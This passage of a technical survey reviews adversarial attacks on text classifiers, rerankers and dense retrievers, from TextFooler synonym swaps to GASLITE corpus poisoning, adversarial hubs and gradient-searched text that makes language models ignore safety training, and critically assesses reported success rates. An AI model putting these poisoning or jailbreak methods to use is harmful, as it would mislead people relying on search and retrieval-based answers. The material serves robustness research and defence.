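Two years later, an attack with looser limits seemed to overturn that conclusion. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, which needs only a model's predictions and their confidence scores, not its weights. It first deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It treats the words whose removal causes the largest falls as the most influential.

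TextFooler then goes through these words in order of influence. For each one, it collects words with similar embeddings and discards those with a different part of speech. It then uses a separate network to compare whole sentences, and discards any candidate that changes the sentence too much. It tries the remaining candidates on the model. If one changes the prediction, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence the most and moves on to the next word.

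Jin and colleagues tested 1,000 texts from each of several collections. On single sentences from film reviews, their attack replaced an average of 16.7% of the words, or about three in a sentence of twenty, and reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It used an average of 166 queries per sentence. On full-length reviews, it replaced only 6.1% of the words and reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%.

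In a control run, TextFooler picked the words to replace at random but chose the replacements as before. BERT's accuracy on the single sentences then fell only to 68.3%. Most of the damage therefore came from finding the right places to edit, as it had with typos.

The altered texts were much less effective against models other than the one under attack. Jin and colleagues took full-length reviews that one of three classifiers had misclassified after alteration and tested them on the other two, which still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. On entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on examples transferred between models was lower, between 49% and 68%.

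These numbers are for classifiers from 2018 and 2019, and a changed prediction is an error only if the altered text still deserves its original label. Jin and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 film-review sentences that had been altered to mislead an older kind of network than BERT. The labels people gave the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. The altered sentences scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 ("dissimilar") to 1 ("similar").

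However, Jin and colleagues also listed cases where the attack went wrong. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In an entailment example, "a kid is running" became "a girl is running". The first sentence of the pair mentions only a kid in a red hat, so the altered sentence no longer follows from it, and a model is right to change its answer.

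### When is a change to a text small?

The usual tests of whether an edit is small are how many letters or words it changes, whether it preserves the meaning and whether the result reads naturally. Edits often pass some of these tests and fail others. A typo changes one letter and usually preserves the meaning, but it looks like a mistake. A good paraphrase preserves the meaning and reads naturally, but it may share few words with the original. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" replaces one word and reads naturally, but it alters the meaning.

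Researchers claim that attacks that swap words for synonyms do well on all three. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues tested this claim for TextFooler and for the attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which uses a genetic algorithm. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4, the level at which people would generally agree.

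These ratings look much worse than the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported. Some of the gap could arise because the two groups rated different texts and TextFooler had attacked different models. But Jin and colleagues also asked about similarity, which is easier to satisfy than preserved meaning. For example, TextFooler changed "A riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The two phrases are similar, but they give different verdicts on a film.

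An automatic grammar checker also found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from the genetic attack. People asked to identify which film-review sentences a computer had altered were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Elephant in the Room*, another 2020 evaluation, also found that most attacks fooled their classifiers but often produced unnatural text and failed to preserve the original label.

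Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits on how far words and sentences could drift, and added the grammar checker to the search. In the three collections where people rated the new texts, the average score for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The success rate collapsed:

| Texts | TextFooler | With stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
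| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the limit on individual words had the largest effect, raising the success rate on the single sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker added only one percentage point.

A low success rate might only mean that the search made too few queries to find the remaining adversarial examples. Morris and colleagues checked this by applying the same strict limits to the genetic search, which used about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. Its success rate on the single sentences was only slightly higher, at 12.0%. Few synonym swaps that preserve meaning therefore seem to mislead BERT. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would handle paraphrases that restructure a sentence.

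Some of the weakness remained. In one of the surviving examples, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" was enough for BERT to label the advice positive instead of negative. Such an edit meets every condition in the definition of an adversarial example, and by this measure BERT was vulnerable in roughly a tenth of the film-review sentences. TextFooler's headline figures had overstated the problem several times over.

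Some later attacks try to keep the text natural while searching for a change. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that swapping tokens one at a time tends to produce nonsense, and points to a 2021 method that uses a text-generating network to produce a whole phrase together. Other attacks set a minimum similarity between the edited and original text, such as the 97% used in *The Silent Saboteur*. Such a percentage means little on its own, because each network measures similarity on its own scale. Morris and colleagues settled on 0.98 for their sentence-comparison network only by checking it against human ratings.

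Attacks on document collections can work without keeping the change small. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, start from an ordinary passage and swap tokens without having to preserve its meaning. They acknowledge that the resulting text reads unnaturally. Since they insert it as a new passage, it only has to get past whatever checks the collection has.

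### One estimate for many models

Zhong and colleagues found their swaps with the estimate from *HotFlip*. They replaced the classifier's error with the average similarity between the passage and a set of queries, and left the rest of the formula unchanged. Researchers have adapted the estimate to other kinds of model just as easily, which is the most direct evidence that classifiers, retrievers and language models share a weakness.

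Wallace and colleagues were among the first to show how general the method was. They averaged the gradient over many inputs to search for triggers, short phrases that mislead a model when added to any input. With only the score changed, the same search worked on text classifiers, models that find answers in a paragraph, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

On an entailment task, adding a single word to the second sentence reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 0.55% on pairs where that sentence followed from the first. "Nobody" was one of the most effective words. Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to biases in the training data, where certain words are strongly associated with certain labels. These words also worked on a third model that had not been used to find them. This resembles the account of non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues, in which models trained on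 the same data learn the same fragile patterns. The match is only partial, because putting "nobody" in front of a sentence hardly preserves its meaning.

From there the method spread to larger language models. *AutoPrompt* (2020) used the estimate to write prompts that draw out what a model has learned. Zou and colleagues modified that algorithm in 2023 to create Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which finds text that gets a language model to ignore its safety training. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) collected more than 15 such search methods in one framework that lets users swap the model and the score. They describe attacks on language models and on dense retrievers as the same optimisation problem, and they successfully applied methods from language model attacks to retrievers.

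Some researchers go further and infer a shared cause. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) writes that prompt injection, hidden triggers and the manipulation of models that grade text "have a common cause", namely that models are sensitive to small variations in their tokens. But this doesn't explain why the models are sensitive. Two networks could be sensitive to small edits for different reasons, one because its training data contained misleading patterns and the other because it must compress a passage into a single vector.

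The estimate only needs a score that changes smoothly with the embeddings, which any network trained by following gradients provides. It works whether or not a higher score means the model is making a mistake. *AutoPrompt* uses it to make correct answers more likely. *ADAPT* (2026) builds on it to find text that activates a chosen feature inside a language model, so that researchers can work out what the feature represents. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to help developers alter their model's output so that competitors cannot easily train on it.

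The method's success shows that all these networks respond predictably enough for a linear estimate to find influential swaps among thousands of candidates. This supports one part of the linear account, that trained networks behave roughly linearly over short distances. It doesn't establish the other part, that they respond to changes that should make no difference. To test that, researchers have to check whether each edit changes the meaning, as Morris and colleagues did for classifiers.

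Mixed evidence on transfer is another reason for caution. If every model had the same flaw in the same place, text optimised against one should mislead the others. Wallace and colleagues' triggers carried over between models trained on the same data, but Zhong and colleagues found that passages optimised against one dense retriever almost never fooled another.

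## How far do typos, synonyms and small edits change a neural ranking?

People who want the same information type very different queries. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) studied a collection in which crowd workers read short descriptions of something to look up, such as the price of a Raspberry Pi computer, and typed a query for each. The workers wrote an average of 57.7 different queries per description. Nobody chose these wordings to attack a model, so they show how far a ranking moves under ordinary differences in phrasing.

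### Accidental changes to the query

Penha and colleagues identified four kinds of edit that don't change a query's meaning: misspelling, reordering words, paraphrasing, and switching between a full question and bare keywords. They automatically altered 243 queries in these ways and ran them through seven ranking methods, two that match keywords and five neural rerankers. On average, nDCG@10 fell by about 20%. On one of their two collections, misspelling a word lowered it by an average of 0.25, while swapping two words lowered it by less than 0.01. In one case, one wrong letter in the product name "theraderm" lowered a BERT reranker's score from 1 to 0.

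Some of the variations helped. Always picking the best version of each query would have raised the average score by 0.08 on one collection and 0.06 on the other.

In two papers from 2021 and 2022, Zhuang and Zuccon reported that dense retrievers built on BERT were sensitive to misspellings too, and researchers soon began to train retrievers to cope with typos. Developers have since moved from BERT to much larger language models as the basis for dense retrievers. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared six of these newer retrievers, which have 4 to 8 billion weights, with two smaller ones of the older design, Contriever and BGE-M3. They altered queries in five ways:

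- misspelling one word, as in "paryt" for "party";
- swapping two words, which turned "who plays the doc in back to the future" into "who back the doc in plays to the future";
- replacing one word with a synonym;
- paraphrasing the whole query automatically;
- removing common function words, which turned "where does the donkey talk in the bible" into "donkey talk bible".

Losses here are percentages of the original nDCG@10. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and passages, one misspelling lowered Contriever's score by about 42%, from 0.407 to roughly 0.24. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores 0.218 on the same queries when they are spelt correctly, so one typo removed most of Contriever's advantage over it. BGE-M3 lost about 17%, and the three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost only 6% to 12%.

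The newer models had much less of an advantage with synonyms. On MS MARCO, replacing one word reduced performance by 22% to 27% across the models, and paraphrasing reduced it by 13% to 20%.

However, automatically chosen synonyms often change what a query asks for. When Penha and colleagues checked their altered queries by hand, they accepted only 37% of the synonyms taken from WordNet, a dictionary database, and 63% of those chosen for their similar word embeddings. Li and colleagues chose at random between these two sources, so if similar rates applied to their queries, about half of the replacements changed the request. One of their examples turns "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". A retriever should return different passages for a different question, so the figure of 22% to 27% probably overstates the weakness. The typo results are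 more reliable evidence, because Penha and colleagues accepted nearly all of the misspellings.

Performance fell more on collections with shorter queries. Paraphrasing reduced it by only about 3% on HotpotQA, whose questions average 17.6 words, compared with 13% to 20% on MS MARCO, whose queries average 6.0. The drop on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions answered from Wikipedia that average 9.2 words, was in between. Li and colleagues suggest that the other words in a longer query make up for the altered one. The collections also differ in subject and difficulty, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

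Typos hurt larger models less. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss from a misspelling on NQ fell from 17.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 10.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Size helped less, and less consistently, with reordering and paraphrasing.

Size can't be the whole explanation. ReasonEmbed also has 8 billion weights and builds on Qwen3, but its developers trained it for queries that require reasoning. One misspelling reduced its performance on MS MARCO by about 27%, more than twice the loss of any of the three general-purpose models. Li and colleagues think training on large amounts of misspelt web text may help, though their experiment doesn't establish this. All eight retrievers are deep networks, yet their losses from the same kind of typo ranged from 6% to 42%. Sensitivity to typos therefore depends heavily on how developers build and train a network, not just on whether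 it is deep.

### Choosing the words that move a document

Authors of web pages have a motive to look for changes that move a ranking. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, described an attack that raises a document's position by replacing words with synonyms. The attacker sees only the order of the top results, without their scores. The attack has three stages:

1. Imitate the ranker. The attacker sends it many queries, treats the documents it places highest as relevant, and trains a surrogate on these examples.
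2. Find the influential words. The surrogate's gradients show which words in the document affect its score most.
3. Substitute. The attack moves the embeddings of those words in the direction that should improve the ranking. For each word, it then picks the synonym closest to the new point. It keeps the synonym only if the document rises in the real ranking.

As in TextFooler, a separate network checks that the edited text stays similar enough to the original.

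Wu and colleagues reported that PRADA beat earlier attacks while changing fewer words. But they counted any rise as a success, including one from 80th place to 79th. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues later tested PRADA against a stricter standard in *EMPRA* (2024). For each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries, they took the results of a reranker based on MiniLM, a small language model, and picked five passages from positions 51 to 100 and five from positions 996 to 1,000.

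As with TextFooler, PRADA's headline success rate overstated what the attack could do. It improved the position of 78% of the passages in the first group, but moved only 3.5% of them into the top ten, and none from the second group. The edits could also be substantial, since PRADA could replace up to 20 tokens and MS MARCO passages average only 56 words. The edited passages no longer read well. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose from 37 to 94 in the first group.

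### Adding text instead of rewording it

Bigdeli and colleagues proposed EMPRA, an attack that inserts new text into a passage without changing the original wording. It takes a sentence from the passage and shifts its embedding towards the query or the top-ranked passage. A second network turns the shifted embedding back into words. EMPRA tries each new sentence at every position and keeps the version with the best combination of coherence and estimated relevance.

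They compared EMPRA with PRADA and with two simple alternatives, asking GPT-4 to rewrite the passage and placing the query itself at the front:

| Change to the passage | From ranks 51–100 into top ten | From ranks 996–1,000 into top ten | Perplexity, first group (originals: 37.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (PRADA) | 3.5% | 0.0% | 94.4 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 65.0% | 28.7% | 49.0 |
| Query placed in front | 86.9% | 47.8% | 45.4 |
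| Added sentence (EMPRA) | 95.6% | 64.9% | 34.4 |

EMPRA's passages were slightly more predictable to a language model than the originals. The attack also worked on two other rerankers, based on ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa. It moved about 90% of the first group of passages and 66% of the second into the top ten.

EMPRA's best results relied on a surrogate trained on the target's answers to 6,837 queries. Bigdeli and colleagues also tested four versions guided by models that were trained on other data and did not imitate the target. These versions moved between 74% and 85% of the first group into the top ten, and between 35% and 48% of the second. None did as well as copying the query to the front of the passage. Bigdeli and colleagues point out that a filter can easily catch such copying, so EMPRA's main advantage without a good surrogate is that its text is less conspicuous.

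An added sentence can also make a passage more relevant. EMPRA may shift a sentence towards the top-ranked passage, which often contains the answer. If the edited passage then contains part of that answer, it should rank higher, and the result isn't an adversarial example in the sense defined earlier. The promotion rates don't separate these cases from real errors.

Copying the query into the passage is a clearer test, because repeating a question doesn't answer it. A typical MS MARCO query has about six words, so the copy makes a passage roughly a tenth longer. Adding it moved almost half of the passages at the bottom of a list of 1,000 into the top ten. Some of them may have contained an answer that the reranker had scored too low, but this is unlikely to explain so many. The reranker was giving passages much higher relevance scores for restating the question.

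A later attack, CRAFT, trains a language model to write the added sentences. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) first had a model draft sentences with the top-ranked documents in view, insert them at several positions, check the new rankings and revise. They then trained a language model on the results, including the failures, and rewarded it for sentences that raised a document's rank more. The trained model writes a sentence in one pass, without querying the target ranker again.

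They report that attacks using fluent text achieve higher promotion rates than earlier attacks on conventional rerankers, embedding-based models and large language models used as rerankers. The newer designs are therefore still vulnerable. The attacks' stated aim is to promote a document "without explicitly satisfying the query", which is the right target for showing an error, but a rise in rank doesn't show whether each promoted document meets that condition.

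### Separating the two effects

Most of these attacks targeted rerankers, but a reranker only receives documents that the retriever has returned. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacks a dense retriever that returns ten documents per query. The attack attaches a whole document on the query's topic to the target document, then replaces words with synonyms, guided by a surrogate model's gradients. The paper also tests each step alone, which helps to separate the effect of rewording from that of added content.

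The table shows how often each method moved a web document into the top ten, by the document's starting rank. The version of term spamming tested overwrites a stretch of the document with query words.

| Method | From ranks 101–200 | From ranks 201–1,000 | From below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term spamming | 37.8% | 27.2% | 15.1% |
| PRADA, adapted to retrievers | 28.4% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Synonyms alone | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
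| Attached document alone | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Both (SentAttack) | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% |

Attaching a relevant document had less effect than replacing words with synonyms. This is surprising if the retriever is measuring relevance, since the attached document is about the query and the synonyms add no information. It may be because the irrelevant original dilutes the relevant addition in the document's single vector, while the synonym search optimises that vector directly. For documents that started below 1,000th place, neither method achieved much alone, but the combination reached 34.9%. The attached text seems to bring these documents close enough for the synonyms to work.

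PRADA did far better here than in the tests by Bigdeli and colleagues. The two studies used different rankers, texts and starting positions, so the gap doesn't prove that dense retrievers are easier to mislead than rerankers.

The synonyms in this study are as doubtful as those in the query experiments. When Wei and colleagues raised the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.80 to 0.90, the share of passages that the full attack moved into the top 1,000 fell from 64.7% to 38.4%. Much of the attack's success therefore depended on loose substitutions. Wei and colleagues didn't require the edits to be imperceptible, and two grammar checkers found 127 errors in 32 of the edited texts. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, rated the texts 3.77 out of 5 for fluency.

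On a mixed set of documents, the attack moved 35.2% into the top ten using a surrogate model, nearly as many as the 38.8% it moved with full access to the retriever. The surrogate had learned from the retriever's own top-ten lists, so transfer was easier than it would be for text made for an unrelated model.

Text optimised to mislead the retriever gained little or no advantage with a neural reranker, which undid much of the damage. Wei and colleagues gave the reranker the retriever's top 100 documents, including the successfully promoted ones. Promoted documents that had started between ranks 101 and 200 landed at position 63.5 on average, and those from below rank 1,000 at 89.7. Only 13.5% of the first group and 4.9% of the second reached the top tenth of the reranked list. Random placement would have put 10% of them there, so these results give little support to Wei and colleagues' conclusion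 that their examples "remain effective against the re-ranker".

### Is keyword search any harder to mislead?

BM25 adds up a contribution from every query word that a document contains, and rare words count for more. It has no trainable weights, so there is no network to attack with gradients. An attacker doesn't need them, because the formula shows which edits work. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, a query word that occurs *t* times in a document of average length contributes

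*rarity × 1.9t / (t + 0.9)*

The second factor is 0 if the word is absent, 1 if it occurs once, 1.61 if it occurs five times and 1.82 if it occurs twenty times. It never reaches 1.9. Repeating a word therefore raises the score, but adding a missing query word raises it more. Copying the query into a document does both, which is why web spammers stuffed pages with search terms long before neural ranking existed.

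*Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) found that BM25 was more biased than BERT towards passages that repeat the query's words many times, and that this hurt BM25's results. But the experiments above show that neural rankers still respond strongly to the query's own words. In Wei and colleagues' tests, crude term spamming beat PRADA's gradient-guided synonyms from every starting range in the table.

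Vulnerability to edited documents also predates deep ranking models. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Goren and colleagues that promoted documents by replacing one passage with another. The rankers in that study learned to weigh hand-designed features.

Typos and synonyms in the query also cause problems for both BM25 and neural retrievers. BM25 loses a query word's contribution if the word is misspelt or if the document uses a synonym instead. Neural retrievers were supposed to fix this by matching meanings, but they only partly succeed. Li and colleagues didn't test BM25 on altered queries, so their results don't show whether it would have lost more or less than the neural models did.

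Other changes affect only neural models, or affect them more than they affect keyword methods. BM25 ignores word order, so swapping two words does not change its ranking. Contriever lost only about 3% on NQ when two words were swapped, but several of the newer retrievers lost more. This may be because most large language models process text from left to right, so moving a word changes how the model represents everything after it, but when Li and colleagues retrained a small model to process text in both directions, its robustness did not consistently improve. BGE-M3 lost about 20% on NQ when function words were removed, whereas BM25 gives these words almost no weight because they are so common. Penha and colleagues likewise found that switching between questions and keywords hurt rerankers based on language models more than keyword methods.

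BM25 and neural rankers differ most clearly in how they treat document words that aren't in the query. Replacing one of these words with another that isn't in the query leaves the document's BM25 score unchanged. In a neural ranker, any word can affect the score, and an attacker can use gradients to find which ones to change. This sensitivity to non-query words is the part of the weakness specific to neural ranking, and it corresponds to an image classifier's sensitivity to irrelevant pixels.

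No experiment described here isolates the neural effect. A search for synonyms that bring a document closer to a query will tend to choose the query's own words where available, which would also raise the document's BM25 score. Isolating the neural effect would require forbidding those substitutions, running both kinds of search on the same edited documents, and asking people whether any had become more relevant. Wei and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the effect's size. Synonyms alone beat term spamming by about nine percentage points for documents that started between ranks 101 and 200, but by only half a point for those that started below rank 1,000.

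## Why can a few inserted passages reach the top of a dense retriever's results?

Most of the edits described so far promoted one document for one query. A corpus-poisoning attacker usually wants a few new passages to appear for many queries, including some that nobody has typed yet. Ten passages among several million can do this because a dense retriever reduces every query to one vector, and the vectors of different queries point in partly similar directions. One passage can therefore be fairly close to all of them.

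### One target for many queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, worked out where the vector of such a passage should point. A passage *p* enters the top *k* for a query *q* when its score beats that of the passage in *k*-th place. An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know this threshold. Counting the thresholds that *p* passes would also give the attacker no gradient to follow, because most small changes leave the count the same. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore replaced the count with the average similarity between *p* and a sample of *n* queries. For dot products, the average of the scores equals the score of the average:

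*(q₁ · p + … + qₙ · p) / n = m · p*, where *m = (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n*

Averaging the sampled query vectors gives the attacker a single target, the mean vector *m*. The attacker can compute *m* without seeing the collection, and then only has to find a text whose embedding aligns with it. Similarity to *m* is a good proxy for how often queries will retrieve a passage. As the search raised a passage's similarity to *m*, the share of new queries that returned the passage in the top ten also rose.

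A short calculation shows how close one passage can get to many queries. Suppose that every vector has length 1, so that the dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The best passage vector then points in the same direction as *m*, and its average similarity to the queries equals the length of *m*. The square of this length is the dot product of *m* with itself:

*|m|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c*

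Here *c* is the average cosine between two different queries. When *n* is large, the length is about √*c*, so the best average similarity is 0.2 if *c* is 0.04 and 0.8 if *c* is 0.64. Both values are higher than *c*, a typical query's average similarity to the others, because averaging the queries cancels most of their differences and keeps what they share.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements that can be used to check this rule. The paper studies encoders that place images, text and sound in one vector space, so that a written query can retrieve a picture. In ImageBind, one of these encoders, the average cosine between image captions was 0.219. The rule predicts a similarity of about 0.47 between the captions and their mean, and the measured value was 0.454.

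They also compared different targets for an attack on 25,000 captions. An image optimised towards the mean was the top result for 85.1% of the captions, compared with 11.8% for an image optimised towards the most central real caption. A real caption has its own distinctive content, which pulls the image away from the others.

### How much crowding helps the attacker

The value of *c* depends on anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. If the embeddings of unrelated texts were spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, a common embedding size, their cosines would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. Real retrievers differ widely. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared toxic statements with unrelated search queries and found an average cosine of 0.016 for the retriever MiniLM and 0.685 for E5.

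Crowding in E5's embedding space raises the scores of ordinary passages too, and an inserted passage has to score higher than those. Closeness to the average query therefore does not by itself explain why inserted passages succeed far more often against E5.

A simplified model shows the net effect. Suppose every vector has a shared part, which is the same for all texts, and a distinctive part at right angles to it. Two unrelated texts have only the shared part in common, which gives them a cosine of *c*. Let *r* be the cosine between the distinctive parts of a query and an honest, relevant passage. Their similarity is then *c + (1 − c)r*. An inserted passage that consists only of the shared part has a similarity of √*c* to every query. It beats the honest passage if

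*r < √c / (1 + √c)*

The inserted passage wins when *r* is below 0.17 for *c* = 0.04, and when *r* is below 0.44 for *c* = 0.64. Crowding therefore helps the attacker, but much less than you would expect from the jump from 0.2 to 0.8. The limit on *r* can't exceed 0.5 however crowded the space becomes, so under these assumptions a retriever that matches the distinctive parts well enough is safe from a single all-purpose passage.

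An attacker is more likely to succeed when targeting queries about a single subject. These queries resemble each other more than queries in general do, so their mean is closer to each of them. An attacker with several passages to insert can divide the queries into groups and aim one passage at each group's mean. Ben-Tov and Sharif proved that finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. They instead used k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby vectors.

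### Long vectors

This assumes that only direction matters, which is true for retrievers that score by cosine. Others use the dot product, which multiplies the cosine by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose the query vector has length 1. A relevant passage whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query scores 0.9, while an irrelevant passage whose vector has length 3 and a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.2 and ranks above it. If an attacker can make a passage's vector long enough, the passage will rank first for every query with which it has a positive cosine.

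Contriever, an older retriever, scores passages by dot product, so a passage with a longer vector can score higher. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much an attack can gain from this. A toxic statement alone scored an average of 0.46 against an unrelated query. Adding copies of the query raised the score to 1.41, and adding optimised text raised it to 3.45. The optimised passages had much longer vectors than ordinary ones, and retrievers that allowed longer vectors were easier to attack.

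The dot product doesn't guarantee that an attacker can produce long vectors. ANCE, another retriever that uses it, gave the toxic statements an average score of 698, and optimisation raised this by only 3%. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't explain why some networks produce long vectors and others don't. Their results show that Contriever is not representative of dense retrievers in general, although earlier studies of poisoning often relied on it.

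### Hubs, natural and adversarial

A hub is a vector that is a near neighbour of unusually many others. Hubs arise without any attack in spaces with many dimensions, because a few items lie near the middle of the data. In a search engine, they are results that keep turning up for unrelated queries. An attacker who aims a poisoned passage at the mean query is deliberately creating a hub.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a deliberate hub can be the top result for far more queries than a natural one. They used ImageBind to search 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub was the top result for 102 captions. They then altered an ordinary photograph, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, the altered image was the top result for more than 21,000 captions, though they had used only 100 captions to make it. The share of captions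 whose top result was the correct photograph fell from 48.4% to 10.9%.

This closely fits the original definition of an adversarial example, because the change is small and the picture still shows the same thing, but the ranking is wrong. The encoders are highly vulnerable even though developers train them by contrastive learning, under which the non-robust features of supervised classifiers had lost most of their usefulness. Either the encoders learn other fragile features, or their vulnerability has a different source.

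In ImageBind, the altered image had an average similarity of 0.392 across all captions, while photographs averaged only 0.311 with their own captions. Photographs cluster in one region of the space and captions in another, and a random photograph had an average cosine of just 0.014 with the captions. The direction the captions share therefore adds almost nothing to an unaltered photograph's score. An attacker who moves an image towards the captions raises its similarity to many of them at once, an advantage that unaltered photographs lack.

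When the queries were also photographs, the unaltered images had the same advantage and the attack was much weaker. In a search over 200 bird photographs with ImageBind, the altered image was the top result for only 5.5% of queries, though it reached the top ten for 87.7%. When captions were used to search sound recordings, one altered recording came first for 52% to 58% of captions, depending on the encoder.

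A hub can also target a single topic. Zhang and colleagues divided the captions into 1,000 groups of similar meaning and made a hub for one group at a time. These hubs were the top result for every caption in their own group and for 8.6% of captions overall. When they grouped captions by a shared word instead, the hubs were the top result for only 28.6% of the targeted captions, perhaps because captions that share a word have less similar vectors than captions that share a meaning.

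### The attack on text

Zhong and colleagues demonstrated corpus poisoning against the dense retrievers of 2023. They clustered a broad mix of target queries with k-means and used the gradient-based search described earlier to write one passage for each cluster. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that the passages also appeared in results for queries from datasets the attack had not used, and that Contriever was highly vulnerable.

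That work assumed that the attacker could insert tokens directly. In practice an attacker inserts text, which the retriever may split into different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised. When Ben-Tov and Sharif reran the attack with text, it sometimes did worse than copying the query into the passage. With E5, it reached the top ten for 35% of single queries, compared with 59% for copying, mainly because the optimised tokens had changed when the retriever split the text.

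The GASLITE attack discards any candidate whose tokens change when it is converted to text and back. It also changes several tokens in each round, and averages the gradient over slightly different versions of the text for a more reliable estimate. Removing any one of these features reduced the attack's success by 5% to 16%.

They tested GASLITE on nine popular retrievers, most of them about the size of BERT, searching the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Each inserted passage began with a fixed statement that the attacker wanted people to read, followed by 100 optimised tokens. The attacker had the retriever's weights but could not see the collection. The results depended heavily on how much the attacker knew about the queries:

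| What the attacker knows | Passages inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for every query tested, on all nine retrievers |
| The subject of the queries | 10 | Top ten for more than half of new queries, on six of the nine |
| Only a broad sample of queries | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of new queries, on most of the nine |

This order follows from the derivation. With only one query, the mean is the query itself, so averaging loses nothing. The mean of queries on one subject represents them fairly well. The mean of queries on everything from politics to finance is not close to any of them, and a single passage aimed at it entered the top ten for almost no new queries. In the test on subjects, Contriever was the exception, because one passage reached its top ten every time.

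Ten passages are about one in 880,000 of this collection, but the proportion matters little because an inserted passage competes only with the original passages that score well for the same query. Most of the 8.8 million are irrelevant to it. In one trial, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a brand of mobile phone and inserted ten passages promoting it. Without optimisation, none appeared in the top ten for any new query about buying a phone. With optimisation, at least one appeared for 76% of them. Passages mentioning the iPhone and related terms appeared for about as many queries, but the collection contained nearly 115,000 of them.

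The passages also worked on a collection they were not made for. Ben-Tov and Sharif took ten passages they had optimised for search queries about Harry Potter and hid them in the text of the novels, which a chat application then split into its own passages. At least one of the ten reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% when the researchers inserted only the attacker's statement.

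### Is the ranking wrong?

The fixed statements in the single-query test were toxic remarks unrelated to the queries. Retrieving them is therefore harder to defend than retrieving an on-topic falsehood, which a retriever may be right to return. Alone, the statements never reached the top ten, and their average cosine similarity with the query under MiniLM was 0.02. Adding the optimised text raised the average to 0.97, and the passages ranked first. Copying the query into the passage raised it only to 0.62.

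The optimised text can contain relevant words. One example for the Harry Potter queries includes "wizard" and the surname of the actor who played him. Some of the gain therefore comes from ordinary keyword matching, but keyword matching can't explain most of it. Filling the passage with sample queries also adds many relevant words, yet in the test on subjects this failed on nearly every retriever.

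The retriever's output is wrong, but the change is not small, because the attacker freely chooses a hundred tokens, more than a typical MS MARCO passage contains. Unlike the altered photographs, the inserted passages meet the definition of an adversarial example only if the whole collection counts as the input.

The superposition experiments left open whether sequences of tokens can reach the damaging points in the vector space. These results show that, for dense retrievers, they can come close. Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect attack by placing the mean query vectors directly among the passage vectors, without finding any text for them. In the attacks on a single subject, GASLITE achieved most of the perfect attack's success on every retriever. The arrangement of the honest vectors is therefore the main limit on the attacker in these attacks, and the difficulty of finding suitable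 words is a smaller one.

### Newer retrievers

Li and colleagues, whose typo experiments appeared in the previous section, also poisoned the same eight retrievers. They optimised passages of 50 tokens against training queries with full access to each model, then tested them on new queries. An attack succeeded if at least one inserted passage appeared in the top 20. The table shows the success rates with 50 passages in each collection:

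| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
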